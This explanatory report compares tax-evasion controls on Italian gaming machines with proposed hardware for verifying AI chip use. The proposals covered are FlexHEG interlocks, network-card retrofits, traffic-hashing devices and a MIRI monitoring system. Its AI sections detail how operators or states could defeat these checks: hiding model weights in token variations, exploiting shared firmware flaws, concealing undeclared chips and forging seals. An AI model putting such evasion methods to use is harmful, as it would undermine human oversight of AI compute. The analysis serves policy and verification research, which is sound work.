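The original contracts charged €50 for every hour that a machine was not connected. At that rate, 136,000 machines that were silent for two and a half years would owe:

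136,000 machines × 21,900 hours × €50 = €149 billion

The €98 billion is about two thirds of this, which is consistent with the hourly penalty if many of the machines stopped transmitting for only part of the period. It was more than six times the official total the public played on the machines in 2006, so no court was likely to collect it.

In March 2008 the concession holders signed a new contract that cut the hourly penalty from €50 to five cents, after a technical commission had reviewed the matter. The investigation was already open by then, according to a newspaper article quoted in the campaign letter *Lettera aperta al capo del Governo e al Presidente della Repubblica*. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the regulator then claimed €70 million for 2004 to 2007. At five cents an hour, the €149 billion calculated above becomes €149 million, so the claim is in the range expected from the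 new rate.

| Sum | Who set it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €98 billion | Prosecutors, first claim | Contract penalties, apparently at €50 an hour |
| €2.7 billion | Prosecutors, second option | A lower alternative |
| About €800 million | Prosecutors, third option | Damage estimated in a report |
| €70 million | Regulator | Penalties under the 2008 contract |
| €2.5 billion | Court of Auditors, February 2012 | Damage to public funds |
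| €349 million | Paid in settlements | 30% of the €1.16 billion admitted to settlement |

The court's figure of €2.5 billion, about €12,000 for each of 207,000 machines, was close to the prosecutors' second option. Virga, in *La potente lobby dei giochi d'azzardo*, says the court based it on late activation of the network, missing connections, and a control system that did not work effectively. The court was judging what the state lost through bad service, which helps to explain why its figure was so far from both hourly tariffs.

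The court also ordered the regulator's former director general to pay €6 million and its director of games to pay a little over €2.5 million, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

In 2013 the government offered a settlement to people and companies that the Court of Auditors had ordered to pay. Virga argues that the government reopened an older scheme specifically for the gaming companies. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the government was counting on the proceeds to help replace a cancelled instalment of property tax, and that the court set the price at 30% of the 2012 sum. It also reported that companies responsible for €1.16 billion of the judgment took part and paid €349 million. That is 14% of the full judgment and less than 0.4% of the original claim.

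Prosecutors had sought €4 billion from one company, Lottomatica. By Blitz Quotidiano's figures, the judgment reduced this to €100 million, 30% of which is €30 million. Blitz Quotidiano also reported that Bplus, which owed €845 million, tried to settle for a tenth of that under an older law. The €349 million therefore came from the settlements, and any later recovery from Bplus or other companies that did not settle would be additional.

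### The concession holders' defence

The companies denied breaking their contracts. Sisal said it had always acted correctly, citing an expert report that the government's digital agency had written for the court and rulings by Italy's highest administrative court, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Other companies blamed the missing data on faulty lines and connection problems.

The Grandi inquiry partly supports them. It blamed the missing connections on technical and procedural inertia throughout the system, and found the network unreliable and insecure in many respects. It also criticised the regulator for lacking a reliable procedure for authorising machines. The orders against two officials suggest the court also thought the state shared the blame.

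Still, bad lines would normally cause scattered interruptions, so they don't explain well why two thirds of the machines sent nothing for years. They don't explain 27,000 machines at one address either. The companies had also agreed to connect the machines. If the lines in a village bar were too poor, a company could have left the machine off until they improved, though it would have earned nothing from it in the meantime.

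### What to do when a machine goes silent

A lost connection looks the same whether a bar owner has unplugged the cable or the telephone company's line has failed, so the network's designers have to decide in advance what happens when a gaming machine goes offline.

The mildest response to a lost connection is to treat it as a fault and let the machine keep running during repairs. This is fair to honest bars, but it lets a cheat claim that every disconnection is a breakdown. Italy still accepts some claims of technical failure. For video lottery terminals, a concession holder can certify that a technical problem occurred and ask the customs agency to cancel or correct the affected accounting messages, and the agency checks a sample. The agency handled only one such request in 2025, according to PressGiochi's *ADM, Bilancio d'esercizio 2025* (2026), so there is little sign of abuse.

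Limiting the total time each machine can be out of contact would make this approach safer. If the limit were 2% of the year, or 175 hours, a cheat who used the whole allowance would avoid about €320 of tax at the 2025 average. Without a limit, the cheat could avoid €16,000 on the same machine.

The authority can also fine an operator for each hour that a machine is silent. The network detects silence by itself, which it cannot do for magnets or altered software. If the authority always charged the penalty, an amount slightly larger than the operator's gain would be enough. Neither Italian rate was close to that amount. On the official figures for 2006, the average machine owed about €10,400 of tax a year, or €1.18 an hour. The original penalty was 42 times the hourly tax, and the later one, five cents, was 4% of it. If a silent machine escaped all tax, its operator would have been €1.13 an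 hour better off after paying the later penalty.

The €50 rate might have worked if the regulator had charged it from the first day, when each company could still have limited the bill by connecting its machines or switching them off. By the time prosecutors calculated several years of penalties at that rate, the companies could not have paid the total.

The strictest choice is to make the machine stop when it loses its connection. The network can't send a stop command to a machine it can't reach, so the machine has to stop by default unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Nevada's 2005 draft standards took this approach for terminals that depend on a server. Stopping by default removes the gain from pulling out the cable, and nobody has to prove intent or collect a fine.

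But every failed connection then costs both the bar and the state money. If connections failed 1% of the time and customers didn't make up the lost play later, stopping every AWP while its connection was down would cost the state about €36 million a year in tax at 2025 levels. In the mid-2000s, the same rule would have shut down most of the machines in the country. The strongest argument for the rule is that the companies would have had to fix the connections before they could earn anything, but the state would also have had to wait for its tax revenue.

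In its reply to the Grandi inquiry, the regulator promised to consider every proposal, but said it would judge each by how far it helped to meet targets for expected tax receipts, taking the needs of the market into account. An authority with such targets has a reason not to switch off machines that bring in tax, even if they bring in less than they should.

The inquiry had proposed something between these approaches. When the central computer detected missing or inconsistent data, the regional office would inspect the machine almost automatically. If the problem recurred, the operator would have to destroy the machine, whatever the reason. The inquiry also wanted clearer rules on when to block a machine, and technical measures to ensure that the block worked. Compulsory destruction seems harsh when the fault may lie with a telephone line. A machine that stored its counts and ran for a day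 or two without contact before stopping would protect honest bars better, though it would depend on the stored counts being accurate.

### Connected machines with false counts

Since the start of 2009, every legal machine has had to contain a microchip from Sogei. By then the police were finding machines that were authorised and connected but sent false figures.

In one investigation in Rome, the machines' papers and connections were in order, but an illegal chip reduced the takings they reported by 80% on average. Investigators in Civitanova Marche found 17 machines that transmitted only a fifth of the real play. A larger case, around Siena and Arezzo, involved more than 1,000 machines and over €35 million in illegal takings. The anti-mafia committee describes all three cases and notes that the bar owners in Rome did not know about the alterations. So the business hosting a machine was not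 always the one that cheated, and the owner of the machines may have gained most.

In the Rome and Civitanova cases, the cheats attacked the path between the game's counter and the network. A rule that shuts down machines when they stop sending data does nothing against this attack, because the messages still arrive on time. The rule may even encourage the attack, since a cheat who can no longer disconnect the machine has to falsify the data.

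The tax police and the regulator responded with a database that compares each machine's average daily takings over three months with the average for its part of Italy (north, centre, south or islands). It sorts low results into three bands: up to 10% below average, 10 to 40% below, and more than 40% below. If the operator of a typical machine hides 80% of its play, the machine falls into the lowest band. But a machine in a busy station bar may take 50% more than average. If its operator hides 30%, its reported takings are 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times the average, so it falls into none of the bands. An honest machine in a quiet village may fall into the lowest band every quarter. Inspectors can use the database to decide where to look, but it has no independent total to check reported takings against, as an energy balance does for electricity.

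### What inspectors find

The best official seizure rate dates from 2010, when about 350,000 machines were in use. The authorities checked 100,000 machines and seized 5,300, or 5.3%. The tax police chose many of their targets with risk indicators, which would push the rate above the true share, but checks of known machines miss unregistered ones.

Recent figures mostly count premises or people. PressGiochi's *Bollettino ADM* (2026) reports that the customs agency, the Agenzia delle Dogane e dei Monopoli, checked 6,230 premises in the first quarter of 2026, which the agency counts as 6.61% coverage. The bulletin's headline figures don't include the share of machines that were irregular. In a national operation in January 2024, the agency and three police forces carried out 580 checks and seized 88 irregular AWPs. They had planned the checks using earlier monitoring, and some were at betting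 shops, so the 88 seizures don't give a rate per machine. The tax police found €15.5 million of evaded machine tax in 2025, according to PressGiochi's *Relazione MEF 2025* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the tax the state collected from machines that year.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps. In *Non così piccoli* (2025), a report on gambling in small towns, the consumer association Federconsumatori complains that the agency published its yearbook for 2023 almost two years late, with only national and regional data.

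No official source divides the irregular machines into altered, disconnected and unapproved ones, but individual cases give some idea. The Agenzia delle Dogane e dei Monopoli's *Sequestrati nel capoluogo partenopeo apparecchi da intrattenimento e raccolta scommesse* (2024) reports that officials in Naples seized 30 AWPs that were neither authorised nor connected. PressGiochi's *Imperia, maxi* (2026) describes 51 machines that a group had bought in Germany and fitted with false official logos. The group could shut them off during an inspection, leaving only the connected machines running as cover. PressGiochi's *ADM. Napoli* (2026) reports another six machines in a room behind a cash desk in Naples.

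PressGiochi's *Lecce* (2026) reports five authorised machines with a hidden second game board, compared with these 87 machines outside the system. The Agenzia delle Dogane e dei Monopoli also found hidden boards in networked machines in 2023, but only because a stray cable made officials suspicious. A machine with no papers is much easier to recognise than one with a hidden board, so the cases probably overstate the share of machines outside the system. But they show that such machines are still common enough for inspectors to find dozens at a time, two decades after the network began.

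The network cannot detect a machine that was never connected to it. It can help indirectly, because an officer with a list of the machines registered at a bar can treat any other machine there as illegal. Players can also check a machine's status with an official app, though someone who wants to play on an illegal machine has no reason to do so.

Fines for irregular machines range from €500 to €3,000 for some breaches and from €5,000 to €50,000 for others, according to VareseNews (2021). The owner of the Naples bar was fined €66,000, or €11,000 a machine. An operator who hides 80% of an average AWP's play saves about €12,800 of tax a year, so an €11,000 fine would not deter him even if he were certain to be caught once a year. A fine of €50,000 a machine would deter him only if his yearly chance of being caught exceeded 26%. If inspectors kept to the 2026 rate for four quarters and never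 visited the same place twice, they would reach about 26% of premises, so even the maximum fine would be barely enough, and only if they found every altered machine. Seizure of the machines, a criminal charge or a suspended licence would add to the deterrent.

Penalties on the concession holders still take a long time. In 2024 the agency imposed penalties for breaches that dated from 2015 and 2016.

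## Interlocks and sealed enclosures proposed for AI chips

Several groups have designed devices that would record the activity of AI chips, roughly as a tachograph records a truck's, and some of the designs would also stop the chip. These chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Developers use many thousands of them together to train a model, or calculate its internal settings from data, and then use more of them to run the finished model. If two governments agreed to limit training, neither could verify the other's compliance by looking at a building full of servers.

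### A processor that can block the chip

The most detailed interlock design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that governments can impose rules on AI only if they can be sure that no credible effort would get around them. Petrie and Aarne describe its two main parts. A guarantee processor checks what the accelerator is doing and is small and simple enough for outsiders to audit. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical interference.

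The guarantee processor could get its information by reading the accelerator's memory, counting its operations or measuring its power consumption. But it would then depend on signals that somebody might falsify, as a tachograph depends on its motion sensor. In the interlock version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that it can access. Under a rule that caps the total amount of computation in a training run, this would work roughly as follows:

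1. The developer sends a job to a group of accelerators, and the data reach the guarantee processors first.
2. The guarantee processors work out what the job involves and add up its operations, exchanging their counts over encrypted links.
3. If the job is within the cap, the data continue to the accelerators. If it is not, the guarantee processors hold the data back.
4. The guarantee processors sign a certificate that the job met the rule, which the developer can show to a government without revealing the model.

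A guarantee processor could also repeat a sample of the calculations to check that the results match the declared job. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has 192 similar computing units, so repeating the work of one takes about half a percent of the chip's computing power.

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack. The protection it needs depends on what the developer has promised. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to confirm what a developer did last year, because an inspector can see whether anyone has opened it. But a developer who promises not to run certain jobs next year could tear off the enclosure and run them. For promises about the future, Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before it can run those jobs. An intermediate option is to derive the unit's secret key from physical measurements of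 the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key and the unit can no longer sign certificates.

A tamper response that disables the chip makes false alarms expensive. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000 (a figure also assumed below) and false alarms disable one in 1,000 each year. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would then lose 100 a year, worth $3 million, without anyone having tampered with them.

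### The network card as an interlock

The chip's manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into the accelerator, where it would be hardest to remove. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work.

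A retrofit would be quicker, and they consider the network card a promising place for it. The card connects the accelerators in a server to the rest of the data centre. Current models can handle 800 gigabits per second and already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. Operators can also swap in another manufacturer's card, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks, so a third party might be able to supply a card with a guarantee processor without much help from the chip designer. The new card would replace a part already on the data path, which would avoid some of the extra joints that make retrofits easy to undo.

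The card can block only data that pass through it. Accelerators in the same server or rack can exchange data over other links, so most of a small job's data might bypass the card. The card can also read the accelerators' memory, but somebody could falsify these readings if they pass through other components.

A large training run is harder to hide because accelerators in different racks have to exchange a lot of data, but this advantage may shrink. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. If much larger models could be trained this way, a slow hidden connection between racks might be enough to get around the card.

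### Who changes the rules

Rules for AI will probably change faster than limits on driving time, so a FlexHEG unit accepts new rules after installation. An update takes effect only if enough of the parties named in advance authorise it. Different updates can require approval from different parties, and an update can change the conditions for accepting later ones.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses updates that expire, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. Expiry would prevent the kind of delay seen with tachographs in 2026, when trucks could keep vulnerable software until their next periodic inspection. But if every approver must agree, one government can hold up a necessary change.

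The same report suggests ways for rival blocs to share control of the hardware. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the unit would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another, or each could make the enclosures for the other's chips. A bloc that seals its rival's chips has a strong incentive to do it well, unlike a tachograph workshop that depends on the haulier for business. Duplicating the parts might raise the cost of the protection from 5% to 10%, which would be tolerable according to the report.

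### Recording traffic without blocking it

Another approach leaves the accelerators unchanged and records what enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, presents a design for a device on the data centre's link to the outside world. The device uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Nobody can feasibly change the data without changing the hash, so a hash commits the operator to a record without revealing its contents.

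The device handles traffic in four steps:

1. It rewrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule, since their timing could carry one too.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party.
3. The operator stores the contents.
4. The inspecting party later selects some of the hashes, and the operator must provide the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

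Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspecting party, so the operator can confirm that only hashes have left the building.

The device does not prevent a forbidden job. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly getting the results out, and even that is difficult, because small variations in a model's answers can carry hidden data. The paper estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, a word or part of a word. If 200,000 accelerators each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

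200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every accelerator serves customers at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers. If the checking facility could repeat each calculation exactly, nothing could be hidden in the variations.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, Cankaya proposes a larger retrofittable system built around similar devices. He is also the first author of the Oxford paper, so the two proposals are not independent support for the approach.

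In the MIRI system, the inspecting party installs network taps around groups of accelerators, along with sensors that watch for suspicious radio or acoustic signals. A group of a few hundred accelerators is enough for monitoring finished models, but monitoring a training run may require one perimeter around the whole cluster. Selected records go to a checking facility inside the data centre, which has at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by each side and one trusted by a third party. Results can leave the facility only if the sets agree.

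Inspectors can change the screening software without replacing any hardware and run the new version on old records. A cheat would therefore have to anticipate checks that did not exist yet. Dutch inspectors could not recheck records from altered tachographs this way, because the records were already false when the device stored them.

| | FlexHEG | FlexHEG on a network card | MIRI system | Oxford device |
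| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks or records | Can do both | Can do both | Records | Records |
| Who installs it | Chip manufacturer, or whoever does the retrofit | Operator or a third party could replace the card | Inspecting party installs taps and sensors | Each side supplies the parts it relies on |
| Who inspects | Software checks jobs; inspectors check enclosures | Same | Both sides, on random samples, with constant monitoring | Both sides watch the outputs; others must guard the site |
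| How rules change | Agreed parties authorise an update | Same | New screening software, without new hardware | The device contains no rules; they apply at the later check |

### What exists in October 2026

None of these systems is complete. In April 2026, Ansari classed FlexHEG as still needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. That is slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. But measuring power is much easier than blocking a job or keeping out someone with good tools.

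ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the three-part FlexHEG report. Philanthropic funders reportedly gave FlexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024, but no FlexHEG projects seem to have been active by early 2026. Petrie and Aarne wanted units ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

Sealed enclosures for other computers are further along. *Private Machines*, a page by the software company HashiCorp about its partner, describes a server certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level in a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines. These enclosures would need substantial changes to handle the heat from accelerators, and it is unclear how well they would resist attack by a state. Attackers have broken an older IBM cryptographic processor,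 and researchers sometimes find serious flaws in the security features of commercial processors.

TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, says in a job advertisement that its product prevents changes to a chip even at the scale of nanometres. A speaker at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference reported demonstrating a tamper response that physically destroys an accelerator. The harder problem is detecting tampering reliably enough that the response doesn't destroy honest operators' chips.

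The Oxford device exists only as a software simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. Speed may not be the main obstacle, since other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at that rate. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months for a demonstration.

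Commercial network taps are already common. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt, according to the MIRI draft. But an exchange generally wants its own record to be correct, so this use is little evidence of how well the taps would resist tampering by the building's operator.

The MIRI system is still a plan, though some components have had early tests. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has compared tap technologies and run first experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data, which would leave no room for a hidden program. The firm is still investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds of links inside data centres. Cankaya has shown on a small model that software can reproduce an accelerator's calculations exactly.

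His open questions also include how to install the taps securely and supply them with power. Interfering with the power supply was one of the ways British drivers defeated their tachographs in the 1990s.

Cryptography might eventually replace the checking facility. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, which is far too slow for checking everything but might be usable for small samples.

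### How a data centre differs from a truck

A large data centre can hold 100,000 accelerators or more on one fenced site, whereas Nevada's slot machines are spread over casinos and bars, and Europe's tachographs are in vehicles that could be anywhere. Far fewer inspectors can therefore watch far more devices at a data centre, and they can stay on site.

The units are also valuable enough to justify spending money on protection. A site with 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each has $3 billion of them. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1 to 2%, or 5% if regulation required it. Even 1% would be $30 million for that one site, which is more than the European Commission's highest estimate of the cost of auditing every tachograph workshop in the EU for a year.

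Repairs that require opening an enclosure give technicians a legitimate reason to break its seal and an opportunity to alter the unit. Based on failures during the training of one of Meta's models, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If a tenth of these required opening an enclosure, technicians would have to break almost ten seals a day.

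The holder may also be a state, or a company that cooperates with one. A haulier can't usually stop the police from inspecting its trucks, but a government can expel inspectors, have its own laboratories forge seals, and practise tampering with copies of the device for years. No court is likely to fine it or imprison its officials.

Inspectors might be stationed permanently at AI chip sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to accept continuous verification at declared sites, using some combination of cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors. If these could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch off the hardware, and inspectors or other approved methods would verify that it stayed off. Under this treaty, a data centre operator might never have the unsupervised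 access to its chips that a haulier has to a tachograph for months at a time.

The work that AI chips do is also secret. A police officer can download and read a tachograph's record, but a data centre's traffic contains trade secrets, customers' data and possibly military work, so the operator has legitimate reasons to keep inspectors away from it. The inspectors' equipment could also be used for spying. This is why the designs rely on hashes, certificates and sealed checking facilities, which add parts that somebody could attack. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust. According to Cankaya, they have failed at anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

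### What inspecting 30 units can find

With a complete list of units on one site, inspectors can choose at random, which police rarely do with trucks. If *p* is the share of units that somebody has altered, *d* is the chance that an inspection finds an alteration, and *n* is the number of units inspected, then:

chance of finding at least one altered unit = 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ

Suppose 10% of the units are altered and inspectors examine 30. If they always detect an alteration in a unit they examine, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If they detect only one alteration in five, the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

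| Share altered | Chance of inspection finding an alteration | Chance that 30 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 96% | 29 |
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 100% | 26% | 299 |
| 1% | 20% | 6% | 1,497 |

These numbers barely change with the size of the site. In the second case, inspectors need to inspect about 149 units whether the data centre has 10,000 or a million. If they return every month to inspect 30 random units, a 45% chance of detection on each visit becomes 84% over three months.

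Checking stored records by computer is cheaper than opening enclosures, so samples can be much larger. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000, provided a check always recognises a false record.

### Why a large training run helps the inspectors

A truck driver can profit from breaking the law with one altered tachograph, but a large training run needs thousands of accelerators at once. An operator that needs 10,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators for three months must alter 10% of them. With only 100 altered units, the same job would take 100 times as long, or 25 years. The operator could shorten that time by choosing a smaller model or a more efficient method.

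Some violations, such as running a finished model for a forbidden purpose, need only a few units. If 10 units out of 100,000 are altered, 150 random inspections that never miss tampering have only a 1.5% chance of finding an altered unit.

A flaw in software that all the units share would remove the inspectors' advantage even for a large run. If the operator found a way to switch off the rules in one guarantee processor without opening its enclosure, the same method would probably work on the other 99,999. Every seal would be intact, so *d* in the formula would be zero for an inspection that only looked at enclosures, and no number of these inspections would help. Similarly, one criminal group supplied altered tachograph software that police later found in thousands of trucks. Using guarantee processors from two makers would reduce the danger, because the operator would need a flaw in each.

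Undeclared chips are a different problem, because inspectors choose which chips to check from a list that omits them. If an operator has 100,000 compliant chips at a declared site and 10,000 unsealed ones in a secret building, every inspection will find only compliant chips. Italy's state network missed unconnected gaming machines in much the same way.

For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes registering chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and expects national intelligence agencies to look for secret sites. Ansari notes that power consumption and heat could reveal large secret sites, though neither would show whether a site was training AI or doing other heavy computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised accelerators. It leaves open whether consumer graphics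 cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

### Tamper evidence against a state

Ansari argues that chip controls should aim for the kind of assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides for nuclear material, and do not need to be tamper-proof. The IAEA combines seals with material accounts, inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. A state that defeats the seals still has to evade the other methods. Physical inspection is the only one of Ansari's six verification mechanisms that governments could use now.

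Petrie and Aarne likewise think tamper evidence is sufficient for verifying past work. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be hard to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. The sampling figures support them if an inspection has a reasonable chance of finding an alteration where there is one. Even a one-in-five chance would be enough with a few hundred inspections, if there are thousands of alterations.

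The main dispute is whether inspections would work that well against a state. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that tampering by a highly capable attacker leaves traces when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can do, and he suspects the problem may never be solved. He would use seals as one layer and have cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment constantly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also says that existing tamper protection may prove inadequate for such high-stakes agreements, and suggests that rival countries develop something better together.

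The one-in-five chance in the calculation is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure for an AI chip enclosure. A state could test its tampering method on copies of the seal and wait to use it until its own experts could find no trace. The chance of detection might then be close to zero for every unit, so thousands of alterations would be no easier to find than one. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on seals and occasional visits. It matters less if inspectors are always present, because the state's technicians would also have to reach thousands of units unseen.

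Cankaya argues for layered checks because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must evade every one of them. If seal inspections, cameras and traffic checks each had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a scheme, together they would expose it about 49% of the time. The checks may not be independent, though, because a government that can bribe or threaten a guard may defeat both the cameras and the seals.

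Inspectors would also have to convince other governments of what they found. A broken seal or a mismatched hash could result from cheating, a clumsy repair or a software fault. Cankaya warns that a state could pass off cheating as a malfunction, but that treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on the steps for deciding whether an anomaly was an error or intentional. European police had the same trouble interpreting broken tachograph seals, which were fragile, but they could send the truck to a workshop and let a court decide.

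Tamper evidence would not stop a state that no longer cares about being caught. It could expel the inspectors, open the enclosures and start a forbidden training run the same week. Other governments would know immediately, but the chips would still work. Only a tamper response, or a licence that expires unless other parties renew it, could prevent the run. Ansari thinks the main objection to such remote control is political, because many states would refuse to let anyone else disable their chips.
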